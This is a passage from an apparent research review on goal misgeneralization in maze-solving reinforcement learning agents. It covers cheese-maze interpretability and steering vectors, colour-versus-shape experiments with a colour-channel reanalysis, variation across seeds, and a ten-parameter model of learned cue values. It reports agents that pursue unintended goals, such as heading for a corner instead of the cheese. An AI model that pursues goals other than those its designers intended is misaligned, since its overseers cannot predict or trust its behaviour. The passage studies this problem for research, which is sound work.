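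The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is more surprising. Discounting depends on how many steps the mouse takes, so once that number is known, the straight-line distance should make no difference. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese triggers the mouse to pursue it.

This conclusion is the least secure of the three. The two distances from the decision square are correlated at 0.886, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The signs of all three effects stayed the same across 2,000 random splits of the data. But the team acknowledged in the discussion below the post that straight-line distance did not improve some of the regressions in a second set of 10,000 mazes.

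The networks trained with other region sizes provide a further check. The table gives the regression coefficients for the odd sizes, each based on about 550 mazes. A negative coefficient means the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese at greater distances.

| Region size in training | Steps from decision square to cheese | Straight line from decision square to cheese | Straight line from cheese to corner |
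|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

For every size from 3 to 15, the mice were more likely to reach cheese that was near the corner and few steps away. The straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect at sizes 3, 11 and 12, and its coefficient was positive at size 14. The mouse may therefore not be attracted at all to cheese that is close only in a straight line.

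Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact coefficients. These also describe which mazes go wrong, not how many, so the value at size 15 could be large even if failures were rare. But it indicates that location still mattered to a mouse that had found cheese across more than a third of the largest mazes. The results for each size come from a single network, so differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

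### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the size 5 network. Each layer of a convolutional network turns the image into a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid is an activation. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations in total. They moved the cheese and found eleven channels in which the high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

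A channel can track the position of the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of the eleven channels with their values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests they carry something else as well.

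The contrast was smaller when averaged over all squares of a maze. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the channels came from a maze with randomly placed cheese and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had expected a bigger difference. He and his colleagues suspect that the average hides large changes at a few important squares.

The researchers then tried to redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point corresponding to a square they chose. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. This worked reliably for squares towards the top right, but less well elsewhere. A member of the team guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right.

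To measure the effect more systematically, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to take each step on the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Real cheese on the same square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

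The researchers could also make the mouse ignore the cheese. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect. Subtracting it often changed the mouse's behaviour in the same way as deleting the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. The subtraction therefore probably hides the cheese from the rest of the network.

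The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered version in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

A commenter on the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode the cheese's location. Turner and colleagues replied that any motivation in a network must consist of simple operations like this one. They added that the channels are not interchangeable. For example, edits to channel 42 affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

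The commenter's reading fits channel 55 better, since moving its high value has much the same effect as moving the cheese. Even so, the experiments indicate that whatever makes the mouse ignore cheese far from the corner probably happens later in the network than these channels. The channels tracked the cheese in different parts of the maze, so the network still represented cheese that the mouse ignored. The mouse also tended to ignore an artificial signal far from the corner, just as it ignored real cheese there.

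### A search for the failure in single channels

Another researcher later examined the last convolutional layer of the same network by comparing its responses to two mazes that differed by a single wall. The position of the wall determined whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes, and in further tests its activations were high when the route to the cheese led up.

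This held almost without exception when the cheese was in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere and channel 121 was highly active at a decision square, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but going up usually led to the corner rather than the cheese. Channel 73 showed a similar pattern for going right. When it was highly active and the cheese was outside the region, going right led to the cheese in about a third of cases and to the corner in about two thirds.

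To check that channel 121 influences the mouse, the researcher set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% before. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel is the source of the failure, because any change that makes the mouse go up less should help when the cheese is at the bottom. A test with the cheese in the top left would be more informative, since the mouse has to go up to reach it.

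The mouse also continued to miss the cheese in nearly half of the mazes, so other channels must contribute. The researcher hypothesizes that many components each push the mouse towards either the cheese or the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. This would explain how the mouse ends up at one or the other, but not why some components respond to the route to the corner.

### One wrong goal or several goals

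Langosco and colleagues interpret the maze results as the mouse pursuing a wrong goal, "move to the upper right corner". Turner and colleagues accept this for the mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner square, but not for the size 5 mouse. They point out that reaching the top right region is not enough to find the cheese, because the mouse still has to get to the right square within it. Pursuing only the goal "go to the top right region" would therefore not have earned full reward in training.

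They think the network learned several goals that become active in different contexts. For example, it pursues the cheese more strongly when the cheese is near the mouse or near the corner, and pursues the corner more strongly otherwise. They expected this from shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many such goals, each tied to situations like those in which it was rewarded. Before the project began, they had used the theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance, although that effect was their least well-supported finding.

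Turner and colleagues also reject the extreme version of a view some people hold, that training selects policies for reward and leaves inductive bias to break ties. If that were right, they argue, the size 5 mouse should always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often earned nothing in training. The mouse doesn't always go to the cheese, so they consider the extreme version refuted.

But the size 5 result doesn't refute it. A mouse that goes to cheese in the top right region and otherwise heads for the corner would earn full reward in every size 5 training level but still ignore distant cheese. Selection for reward, with inductive bias as a tie-breaker, could produce this mouse. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the extreme view, since it would imply that networks simply memorise their training levels.

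The order of learning might explain the mixture. The mouse may first have learned to head for the top right, which brings it close to the cheese in every large maze, and only later to look for the cheese itself. Turner and colleagues say that too little training was not the problem. But if the leftover habit doesn't reduce reward in the training levels, further training on the same levels would do little to remove it.

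Turner and colleagues are nevertheless right that "go to the corner" is a poor description of the size 5 mouse. It reached the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and in some mazes it went to neither. The network uses both the cheese and the location, and how much each counts depends on the maze.

Whether the mouse has several goals or one goal with conditions is partly a question of wording. But the claim that it has several can be tested if it means that separate parts of the network pull the mouse towards the cheese and towards the corner. The experiment that combined the two vectors supports this, because hiding the cheese did not cancel the added pull towards the corner. The evidence for a separate corner goal is weaker than the evidence for a cheese goal, because the researchers identified channels only for the cheese. They did not find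 a part of the network that they could switch off to stop the mouse from going to the corner.

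## A maze with a yellow line, tested for colour against shape

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, one cue was an object and the other was a place or a direction. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which both cues belonged to the same object. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it in a random place in every training level, so no corner or direction predicted the reward. The goal was always a yellow line, so an agent could find it by its colour or its shape. They call this "observation ambiguity", because the image contains several features that identify the goal.

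The yellow line combined both cues, so testing colour against shape required new objects. Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem, each in a random place. Unlike in CoinRun, the test levels no longer contain the rewarded object, so the training reward doesn't determine which new object is the better substitute. They therefore count going to the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

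The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. With so few episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 94%. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding episodes in which the gem lay on the only route to the red line. If they kept those, the 89% includes some episodes in which an agent heading for the red line would also have reached the gem.

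### Objects that vanish from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked why the agent chose the gem. They started with the original code and settings, and soon found that the agent's images were too small to show the objects reliably. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking completely erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Any object still visible was one to four coloured pixels, hardly enough to show a shape.

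The objects also differed in ways unrelated to the intended comparison. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the yellow line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak because the agent often could not see the red line. As a rough estimate, suppose the two objects vanish independently and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see. Only the gem is visible in 40% of levels and only the line in 10%, so this agent would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. That is well below the observed 89%, so the agent probably did favour the gem when it could see both. But because the line often vanished, it is hard to tell what the agent was responding to, and with so few pixels, shape had little chance to affect its choice.

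The yellow line must often have vanished during training too, and the agent still had to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search rule, such as following the left-hand wall. Some agents in their later experiments reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, against 96 for a randomly moving agent, so these agents had evidently learned some way of searching.

### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

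Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences by building a simpler version of the game. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, and fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares so the shapes stayed visible after shrinking. They also changed the maze generator to avoid dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ended a test episode.

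A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent trained in the new maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. The researchers then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

They measured each agent's skill by its average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96. The average could be misleading if an agent solved most levels and got stuck in the rest, but they found that this rarely happened. They measured each agent's preference by the share of levels in which it touched a given object first.

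To estimate the chance pickup rate, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that always heads for the gem would therefore touch the other object first in about a fifth of levels, so they treat 80% as a full preference. By the same reasoning, 20% is a full preference for the other object and 50% is no preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share $q$ of levels and for the line in the rest, it touches the gem first with probability

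$$p=0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q.$$

A score of 65% therefore means the agent headed for the gem in about three quarters of levels. The chance rate is approximate and may differ between agents that take different routes.

### Red, green and blue lines

When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents remained skilful and strongly preferred the gem. Several others were just as skilful but had no preference.

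Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many of them now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents were looking for yellow things, the change should have made no difference, because green is no closer to yellow than red is. Most agents kept their skill with the green line, but some became less skilful with a blue one.

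These results make sense given how the network receives colour. Each image is input as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, called channels, for red, green and blue light. There is no separate channel for yellow, so a pure yellow pixel has the value 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue channel. The table shows in which channels each object stands out against a black background.

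| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (rewarded in training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

In training, the network can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and the reward is the same whichever it uses. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that learned to use only the green channel can detect only the gem, so it goes there and appears to prefer colour to shape. If a green line replaces the red one, both objects are equally bright in the green channel. The agent then goes to the line, which has the familiar shape, and so appears to prefer shape.

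An agent that relies on the red channel can detect the red line and the gem but not a green line, so it does the reverse and goes to the gem when the alternative is green. An agent that adds the two channels gets a stronger signal from the gem than from either line, and may choose the gem whether the line is red or green. None of these agents can detect a blue line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents detect the goal through a particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. The apparent general preference for colour was largely a side effect of that choice. Shape probably still plays some part. Without it, an agent that relied on the green channel should not prefer a green line to an equally bright gem.

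### Training on a black background

The channel explanation seems to predict that red and green lines should do about equally well against the gem, since yellow contains as much red as green. But with the original backgrounds, the gem beat the red line far more consistently than it beat the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the game's background textures caused the difference, because they are not evenly distributed across the three channels. A yellow line stands out better in a channel where the background is dark, and it can show up in the blue channel as a dark line on a bright texture.

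They therefore trained 100 new agents with a plain black background and tested them in 14 setups. The agents' choices between a red line and the gem were now much more like their choices between a green line and the gem. When they chose between a red line and a green line, roughly as many preferred one as the other, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Some asymmetry remained, because the agents that preferred the red line lost some skill and those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse may be responsible.

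Another variant used a grey background, against which every line is visible in all three channels. The difference between red and green lines disappeared there too, although the agents lost much more of their skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also ran a more direct test on the black-background agents. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. They used each agent's preference between the two lines to predict its preference between the gem and the red line. The regression had an $R^2$ of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

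They call this relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected. Chance in the test levels can explain little of the remaining 44%, because the standard error of a score based on 1,000 levels is at most 1.6 percentage points. Most of it must come from real differences between agents, or from a relationship that a straight line doesn't fit. Some of the 56% may also have a cause other than the channel explanation. Both tests include a red line, so anything else that made some agents bad at finding red lines would also produce a correlation.

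One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which clearly doesn't fit reliance on a single colour channel. An agent that relied only on the green channel would not have detected the red line, and one that relied only on the red channel would not have chosen the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this agent may have learned both features, with a weaker preference for green than for lines.

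A further experiment fits even less well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the object. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so agents relying only on that channel should have chosen the line. The researchers say they cannot explain the split.

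A possible explanation is that the green channel mattered even though it carried no information about the goal in training. A yellow line adds a green signal that these networks had never received from an object. Training had not taught them how to respond to it, so their response may have depended on what was left of their random initial weights. The extra signal might attract the agent in some networks and repel it in others. Two other observations fit this explanation. One agent trained on the red line competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green, although it had never been rewarded for anything blue. And when a red line was paired with a green or blue one, some agents touched the red line first in more than 80% of levels, which is more often than they would have by simply heading for it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps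 because they took it for a wall.

### What the seed alone can change

In the green-line test, one agent could prefer the line and another the gem, even though both had learned the original task and their training runs differed only in the random seed. Measuring how well they collected yellow lines would not have revealed this difference.

To find out how large such differences can get, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can detect the line in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, then searched the results for unusual agents by sorting, clustering and outlier detection.

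Some of the unusual agents are easy to interpret in terms of channels:

- Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. Yellow lacks only blue, so these agents seem to have ignored the blue channel.
- One agent had a very strong preference for blue lines and lost its skill when it had to choose between a red and a green line, as one would expect if it relied on the blue channel alone.
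- Another agent had a similarly strong preference for blue but coped well with red and green lines, so it must have been able to use another channel when blue was missing.

Other agents are harder to explain. One strongly favoured purple lines but performed worse than a random agent whenever both lines appeared in only a single channel. Another had learned to find a white line, yet lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines. Only one of the 512 agents remained highly skilful while strongly preferring a white gem, a full match in colour, to a yellow line, a match in shape.

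Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that about 1 in 500 agents is such an outlier, but the estimate is loose, since a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. They also found these agents by searching a large table for anything odd, which will turn up some flukes. For example, one agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the preferences were so close to even that the researchers attribute the cycle to chance. Sampling error can't, however, produce a strong preference measured over 1,000 levels.

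These experiments don't show whether the initial weights or the training levels were responsible, because the seed fixes both. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) separately varied the initial weights, with five seeds, and the order of the data, with three, in models trained on a fixed dataset. Neither affected accuracy on data like the training data, but both affected accuracy on a new kind of data, about equally. In the most extreme case, changing just one of them shifted accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. If agents in mazes behave similarly, fixing the training levels would not be enough to make their preferences predictable.

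### Naming the cue and trusting the run

The original experiment had the agent choose between colour and shape, two features that a person would notice. A person sees yellow as a single property and a red line as an obvious mismatch with it, but the network received yellow as two separate signals and needed only one of them. Saying that such a network "follows colour" or "follows shape" can be right in one test and wrong in the next. To identify the cue, an experimenter has to vary the signals that the network receives, which the green line did almost by accident.

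Even then, the agent's goal may have no short description. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice of goal was often inexplicable.

Experiments with image classifiers, networks that assign labels to pictures, are another reason not to assume a general rule about colour and shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. Three kinds of network relied on colour far more than on the other cues, with little variation over ten random initializations. The researchers attribute this to simplicity, and found that solutions based on the preferred cues occupy a much larger part of the space of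 possible parameters. This supports, at least for classifiers, the guess that agents learn simple goals because more networks implement them.

The tasks may explain why colour won so reliably there but not in the maze. A classifier that sorts objects by colour has to tell several colours apart, which it usually can't do with one colour channel. The maze agent only had to tell one object from its surroundings. Training never required it to distinguish yellow from red or green, so it didn't need to learn yellow as a colour.

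In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found the opposite preference, for shape over colour, in classifiers trained on photographs. They showed each network an object with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and recorded which of the two it treated as the same kind of thing as the first. Fifteen networks that differed only in their seeds chose the shape match 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical and didn't predict how strongly they favoured shape. Shape also outweighs colour in Brown and Young's maze agents.

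With textured backgrounds and a red line, the result was the same for most seeds, so repeating the run with other seeds, as Langosco and colleagues did, did not reveal that the result depended on the choice of red. Testing with a different object revealed this. With a green line, the result varied by seed, so an experimenter who tested a single agent could have reported a preference for either shape or colour.

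The number of runs needed depends on how rare the exceptions are. If a share $s$ of seeds produces a different preference, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-s)^n$. Five runs have about a 97% chance of revealing a preference that half of all seeds produce. To have a 95% chance, it takes 29 runs for a preference that a tenth of seeds produce, and about 1,500 for one that 1 in 500 seeds produce. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could do that many runs because their maze was tiny. They note that repeating the experiment on the largest AI models isn't feasible, so a finding about what one trained copy of such a model has learned may not hold for another.

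## Mazes with coloured shapes, where training history predicts the preferred cue

Each agent in the yellow-line experiments learned to reach one kind of object. In a May 2026 study, Brown and Young trained agents on many different objects, often on two in succession. They asked whether an agent's training history is enough to predict which objects it will choose later.

Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The generator discards any maze with a free square that the agent can't reach. Most squares are free, so an agent can usually walk around an object it isn't heading for, which is often impossible in Procgen's mazes because they have no loops. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every other step. The agent's input is a colour image of the maze, 128 by 128 pixels, with 16 by 16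 pixels for each square.

Each goal object is red, blue or black and is a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring, which makes 12 combinations. An agent trains on one combination at a time, such as a red cross, and the object lies in a random place. Colour and shape always coincide in training, so an agent trained on red crosses could be looking for red things, for crosses or for both.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so they expected the results to mirror each other. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. To build a predictive model, they added 190 agents from training pipelines that included distractors, which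 are objects that give no reward, bringing the total to 298.

All agents then took the 276 tests with two objects. Some of the 24 test objects had a colour (green) or a shape (a filled circle or a hollow diamond) that no goal object had.

### Do the choices form a ranking?

An agent might behave erratically when it meets two objects it was never trained to choose between. It might also have a preference in each pair without the preferences fitting together. Brown and Young tested this by checking whether one score per object could account for all of an agent's choices. They used the Elo system, best known from chess, in which the probability of choosing object $a$ over object $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

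$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_a-V_b)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Scores can't represent a cycle, so they would poorly describe an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The researchers also entered "no object" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so the agent is more likely to miss an object with a negative score than to reach it.

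For each agent, they split the 276 pairs into four groups and predicted the choices in each group using scores fitted on the other three. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs (standard error 0.18 percentage points), the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often, compared with 50% for guessing. The 89.73% figure excludes pairs in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

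This is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences, since nothing in training required their choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. It doesn't show that they had goals in any richer sense, because a network that only responds more strongly to some pixel patterns than to others would also rank the objects consistently.

### Which cues the agents valued

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a colour or shape by averaging its scores over all the objects that had it. Among agents with one stage of training, shape generally outweighed colour. The cross was the strongest cue and black was the weakest.

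The general pattern has a clear exception, in which the preference for red depended on the shape paired with it in training. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

The average also overstates the advantage of shape, because it includes agents trained on black objects. The walls are black too, so an agent can't find a black ring by heading for anything black and has to use the shape. These agents did generalize by shape. Only the red and blue objects provide a fair comparison between colour and shape.

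Agents trained in two stages still valued the cues from the first stage. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither cue had been rewarded for 3 million steps. To test whether this held generally, the researchers compared training pipelines that differed only in one cue of the first goal. Agents valued a cue much more when their first goal had included it than when another cue had replaced it.

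Without distractors, the second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so a preference for them did not reduce an agent's reward. The result therefore shows that old preferences survive when they don't reduce reward. An agent that regularly met blue diamonds in its second stage, and wasted steps on them, might well stop pursuing them.

Preferences from the first stage also affected what the agents learned in the second. When the agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Across the two-stage pipelines, agents' preference for a cue that appeared in both goals grew stronger, while their preference for the new cue stayed weak. In some pipelines, the agent's reward didn't drop when the goal changed, because the agent already followed the shared cue to the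 new object.

The order of the stages matters when the two goals share a cue. In such pairs, agents often valued crosses much less when the cross was in the second goal than when it was in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no cue.

Agents trained on a wider range of cues pursued more kinds of object. Most agents ignored most objects and had negative average scores, but the averages rose with the number of colours and shapes in training.

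### Why shape won here and colour seemed to win with the yellow line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the yellow-line agents' apparent preference for colour came largely from the colour channel each agent happened to use. Many agents lost this preference when the line was green. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both also show that the preferred cue depends on the particular objects, since agents preferred red to the diamond but the cross to red.

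Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape as a cue to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, and cite earlier work on image classifiers that favoured shape. This can't be the whole explanation, because the yellow-line agents also had convolutional networks, and so did the classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues that relied on colour.

Image size is another possible explanation. Objects in the original yellow-line maze were often too small to show a shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's smaller maze gave each square about 13 pixels, close to Brown and Young's 16, and most agents there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Larger images may make agents more likely to follow shape, but they were not enough to make most of these agents do so.

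The background may matter more. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a pure red object. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes can't be black, because black walls and objects have to stand out against it. If it is white, a red object appears dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object appears dark in the red and green channels. An agent that relied on the green channel would see both objects equally well and could tell them apart only by shape. This would favour shape, but nobody has tested it.

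The networks also differed. The yellow-line agents had 15 convolutional layers, whereas Brown and Young's had three, the first with large filters of 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers also used different shapes, and no one has measured how easily either network learns to recognise a line. The explanation for the difference in results remains a conjecture until someone compares the networks fairly, by training both on the same objects with the same background. The experiments do establish that neither colour nor shape is the preferred cue in general.

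### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from the list of objects it trained on. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten hidden numbers, equal to the total number of colours and shapes. It then simulates how training would change those numbers.

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The hidden numbers form a second list, $w$. The value of an object to the agent is

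$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. In the simplest case, $S$ has entries only on its diagonal, one saliency $s_i$ for each cue. An object's value is then the sum of $s_iw_i$ over its colour and its shape, so the model treats a red cross as worth whatever red is worth plus whatever a cross is worth.

Values determine choices. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ with probability

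$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

In simulated training, the agent meets only the goal object $g$ and reaches it with probability $p=e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. Training raises $p$, but the model adds a bonus for randomness, the entropy $h(p)$, weighted by a constant $\tau$. Without the bonus, the goal's value would grow forever. The quantity to maximise is $p+\tau h(p)$, and the model repeatedly moves $w$ in the direction that increases it fastest:

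$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g.$$

The factor $1-\tau v_g$ shrinks to zero as the goal's value approaches $1/\tau$, so learning stops there. The last factor, $S^T\phi_g$, determines the direction of the change. With a diagonal $S$, only the hidden numbers for the goal's colour and shape change, each in proportion to its saliency.

A cue with double the saliency gains value four times as fast, because its hidden number grows twice as fast and each unit of that number adds twice as much value.

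Because the direction stays the same throughout a stage, the end point has a simple formula. Starting from $w_0$, training ends at

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi_g,$$

where $v_g$ is the goal's value at the start of the stage. All the lists $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $1/\tau$ form a flat surface in ten-dimensional space, called a hyperplane. The formula moves $w$ to the nearest point on that surface, which mathematicians call a projection. In other words, training makes the smallest change to the hidden numbers that brings the new goal up to full value. A second stage projects the result onto the hyperplane of the second goal.

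### An example with three cues

Suppose cue A has a saliency of 2 and cues B and C each have a saliency of 1. All hidden numbers start at zero, and learning stops when the goal's value reaches 5.

In the first stage, the goal always has both A and B. The hidden numbers grow in the ratio 2 to 1, so the values grow in the ratio 4 to 1. When the values add up to 5, A has a value of 4 and B has a value of 1. The cues are then separated, with A on one object and B on another, and nothing else of value on either. In episodes where the agent reaches an object, the odds in favour of A are $e^{4-1}$, or about 20 to 1, so it reaches A about 95% of the time. The agent has this strong preference because A's saliency is twice B's, even though both cues were rewarded equally.

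In the second stage, the goal has cues A and C. A already gives it a value of 4, so only 1 point is missing. The cues share that point in the same 4 to 1 ratio, so A gains 0.8 and C gains 0.2.

| Training | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A with B, then A with C | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A with C from scratch | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Without the first stage, C would have gained 1, five times as much as it did. B keeps its value of 1 because the second stage never updates it. The agent would prefer B to C by odds of about 2.2 to 1, although only C was part of its most recent goal. The example thus reproduces three effects: a shared cue grows stronger, a new cue is learned weakly, and an old cue keeps its value.

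Psychologists know a similar effect in animal learning, called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which explains blocking in the same way.

In the model, the order of the two stages doesn't matter if their goals share no cue and $S$ is diagonal, because the stages then change different hidden numbers. Order does matter if the goals share a cue, because the first stage uses up part of the value that the second would have distributed. In the example, swapping the stages would leave C with 1 and B with 0.2.

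The model also predicts the result of the untried CoinRun experiment, in which coins are placed randomly at first and then always at the end of the level. The coin would already have its full value when the second stage began, so the agent would learn nothing about the end and would keep seeking coins. This prediction may not hold, because CoinRun's cues are less alike than a colour and a shape.

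A distractor that shares the goal's colour reduces the update for that colour. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus, so an agent looking for red things wastes steps on the plus. Let $p_g$, $p_d$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal, the distractor or neither. With a diagonal $S$, the update for the cross is proportional to $1-p_g$ and the update for the plus to $-p_d$. Red belongs to both objects, so its update is proportional to their sum, $1-p_g-p_d = p_0$. Once the agent nearly always reaches one object or the other, the update for red is close to zero, while the update for the cross stays positive as long as the agent sometimes goes to the plus.

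### What the fitted model shows

The round numbers in the example are illustrative. Brown and Young fitted the real values to the choices of all 298 agents, across about 82,000 combinations of agent and test. The model has 57 adjustable constants: 55 entries of $S$, the constant $\tau$ and a common starting value for the hidden numbers. All agents share these constants, so two agents can differ in the model only through their training history.

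The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so a goal's value settles near 1.43 instead of 5. With saliencies of 2 and 1, and values again starting from zero, A would have a value of about 1.15 and B about 0.29. The ratio is still 4 to 1, but A would win only about 70% of the separated tests, which is a much weaker preference.

The product $SS^T$ shows how readily each cue gains value. Its diagonal entries correspond to the squared saliencies in the example. The table lists these entries for the colours and shapes that appeared in training goals.

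| Cue | Learning strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than red and blue. This matches the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond. Each pipeline had only one seed, so that agent alone would be weak evidence, but the estimate of the diamond's strength uses every agent that trained with diamonds. Blue and red are nearly equal in strength, which supports the decision to leave out blue in the second stage.

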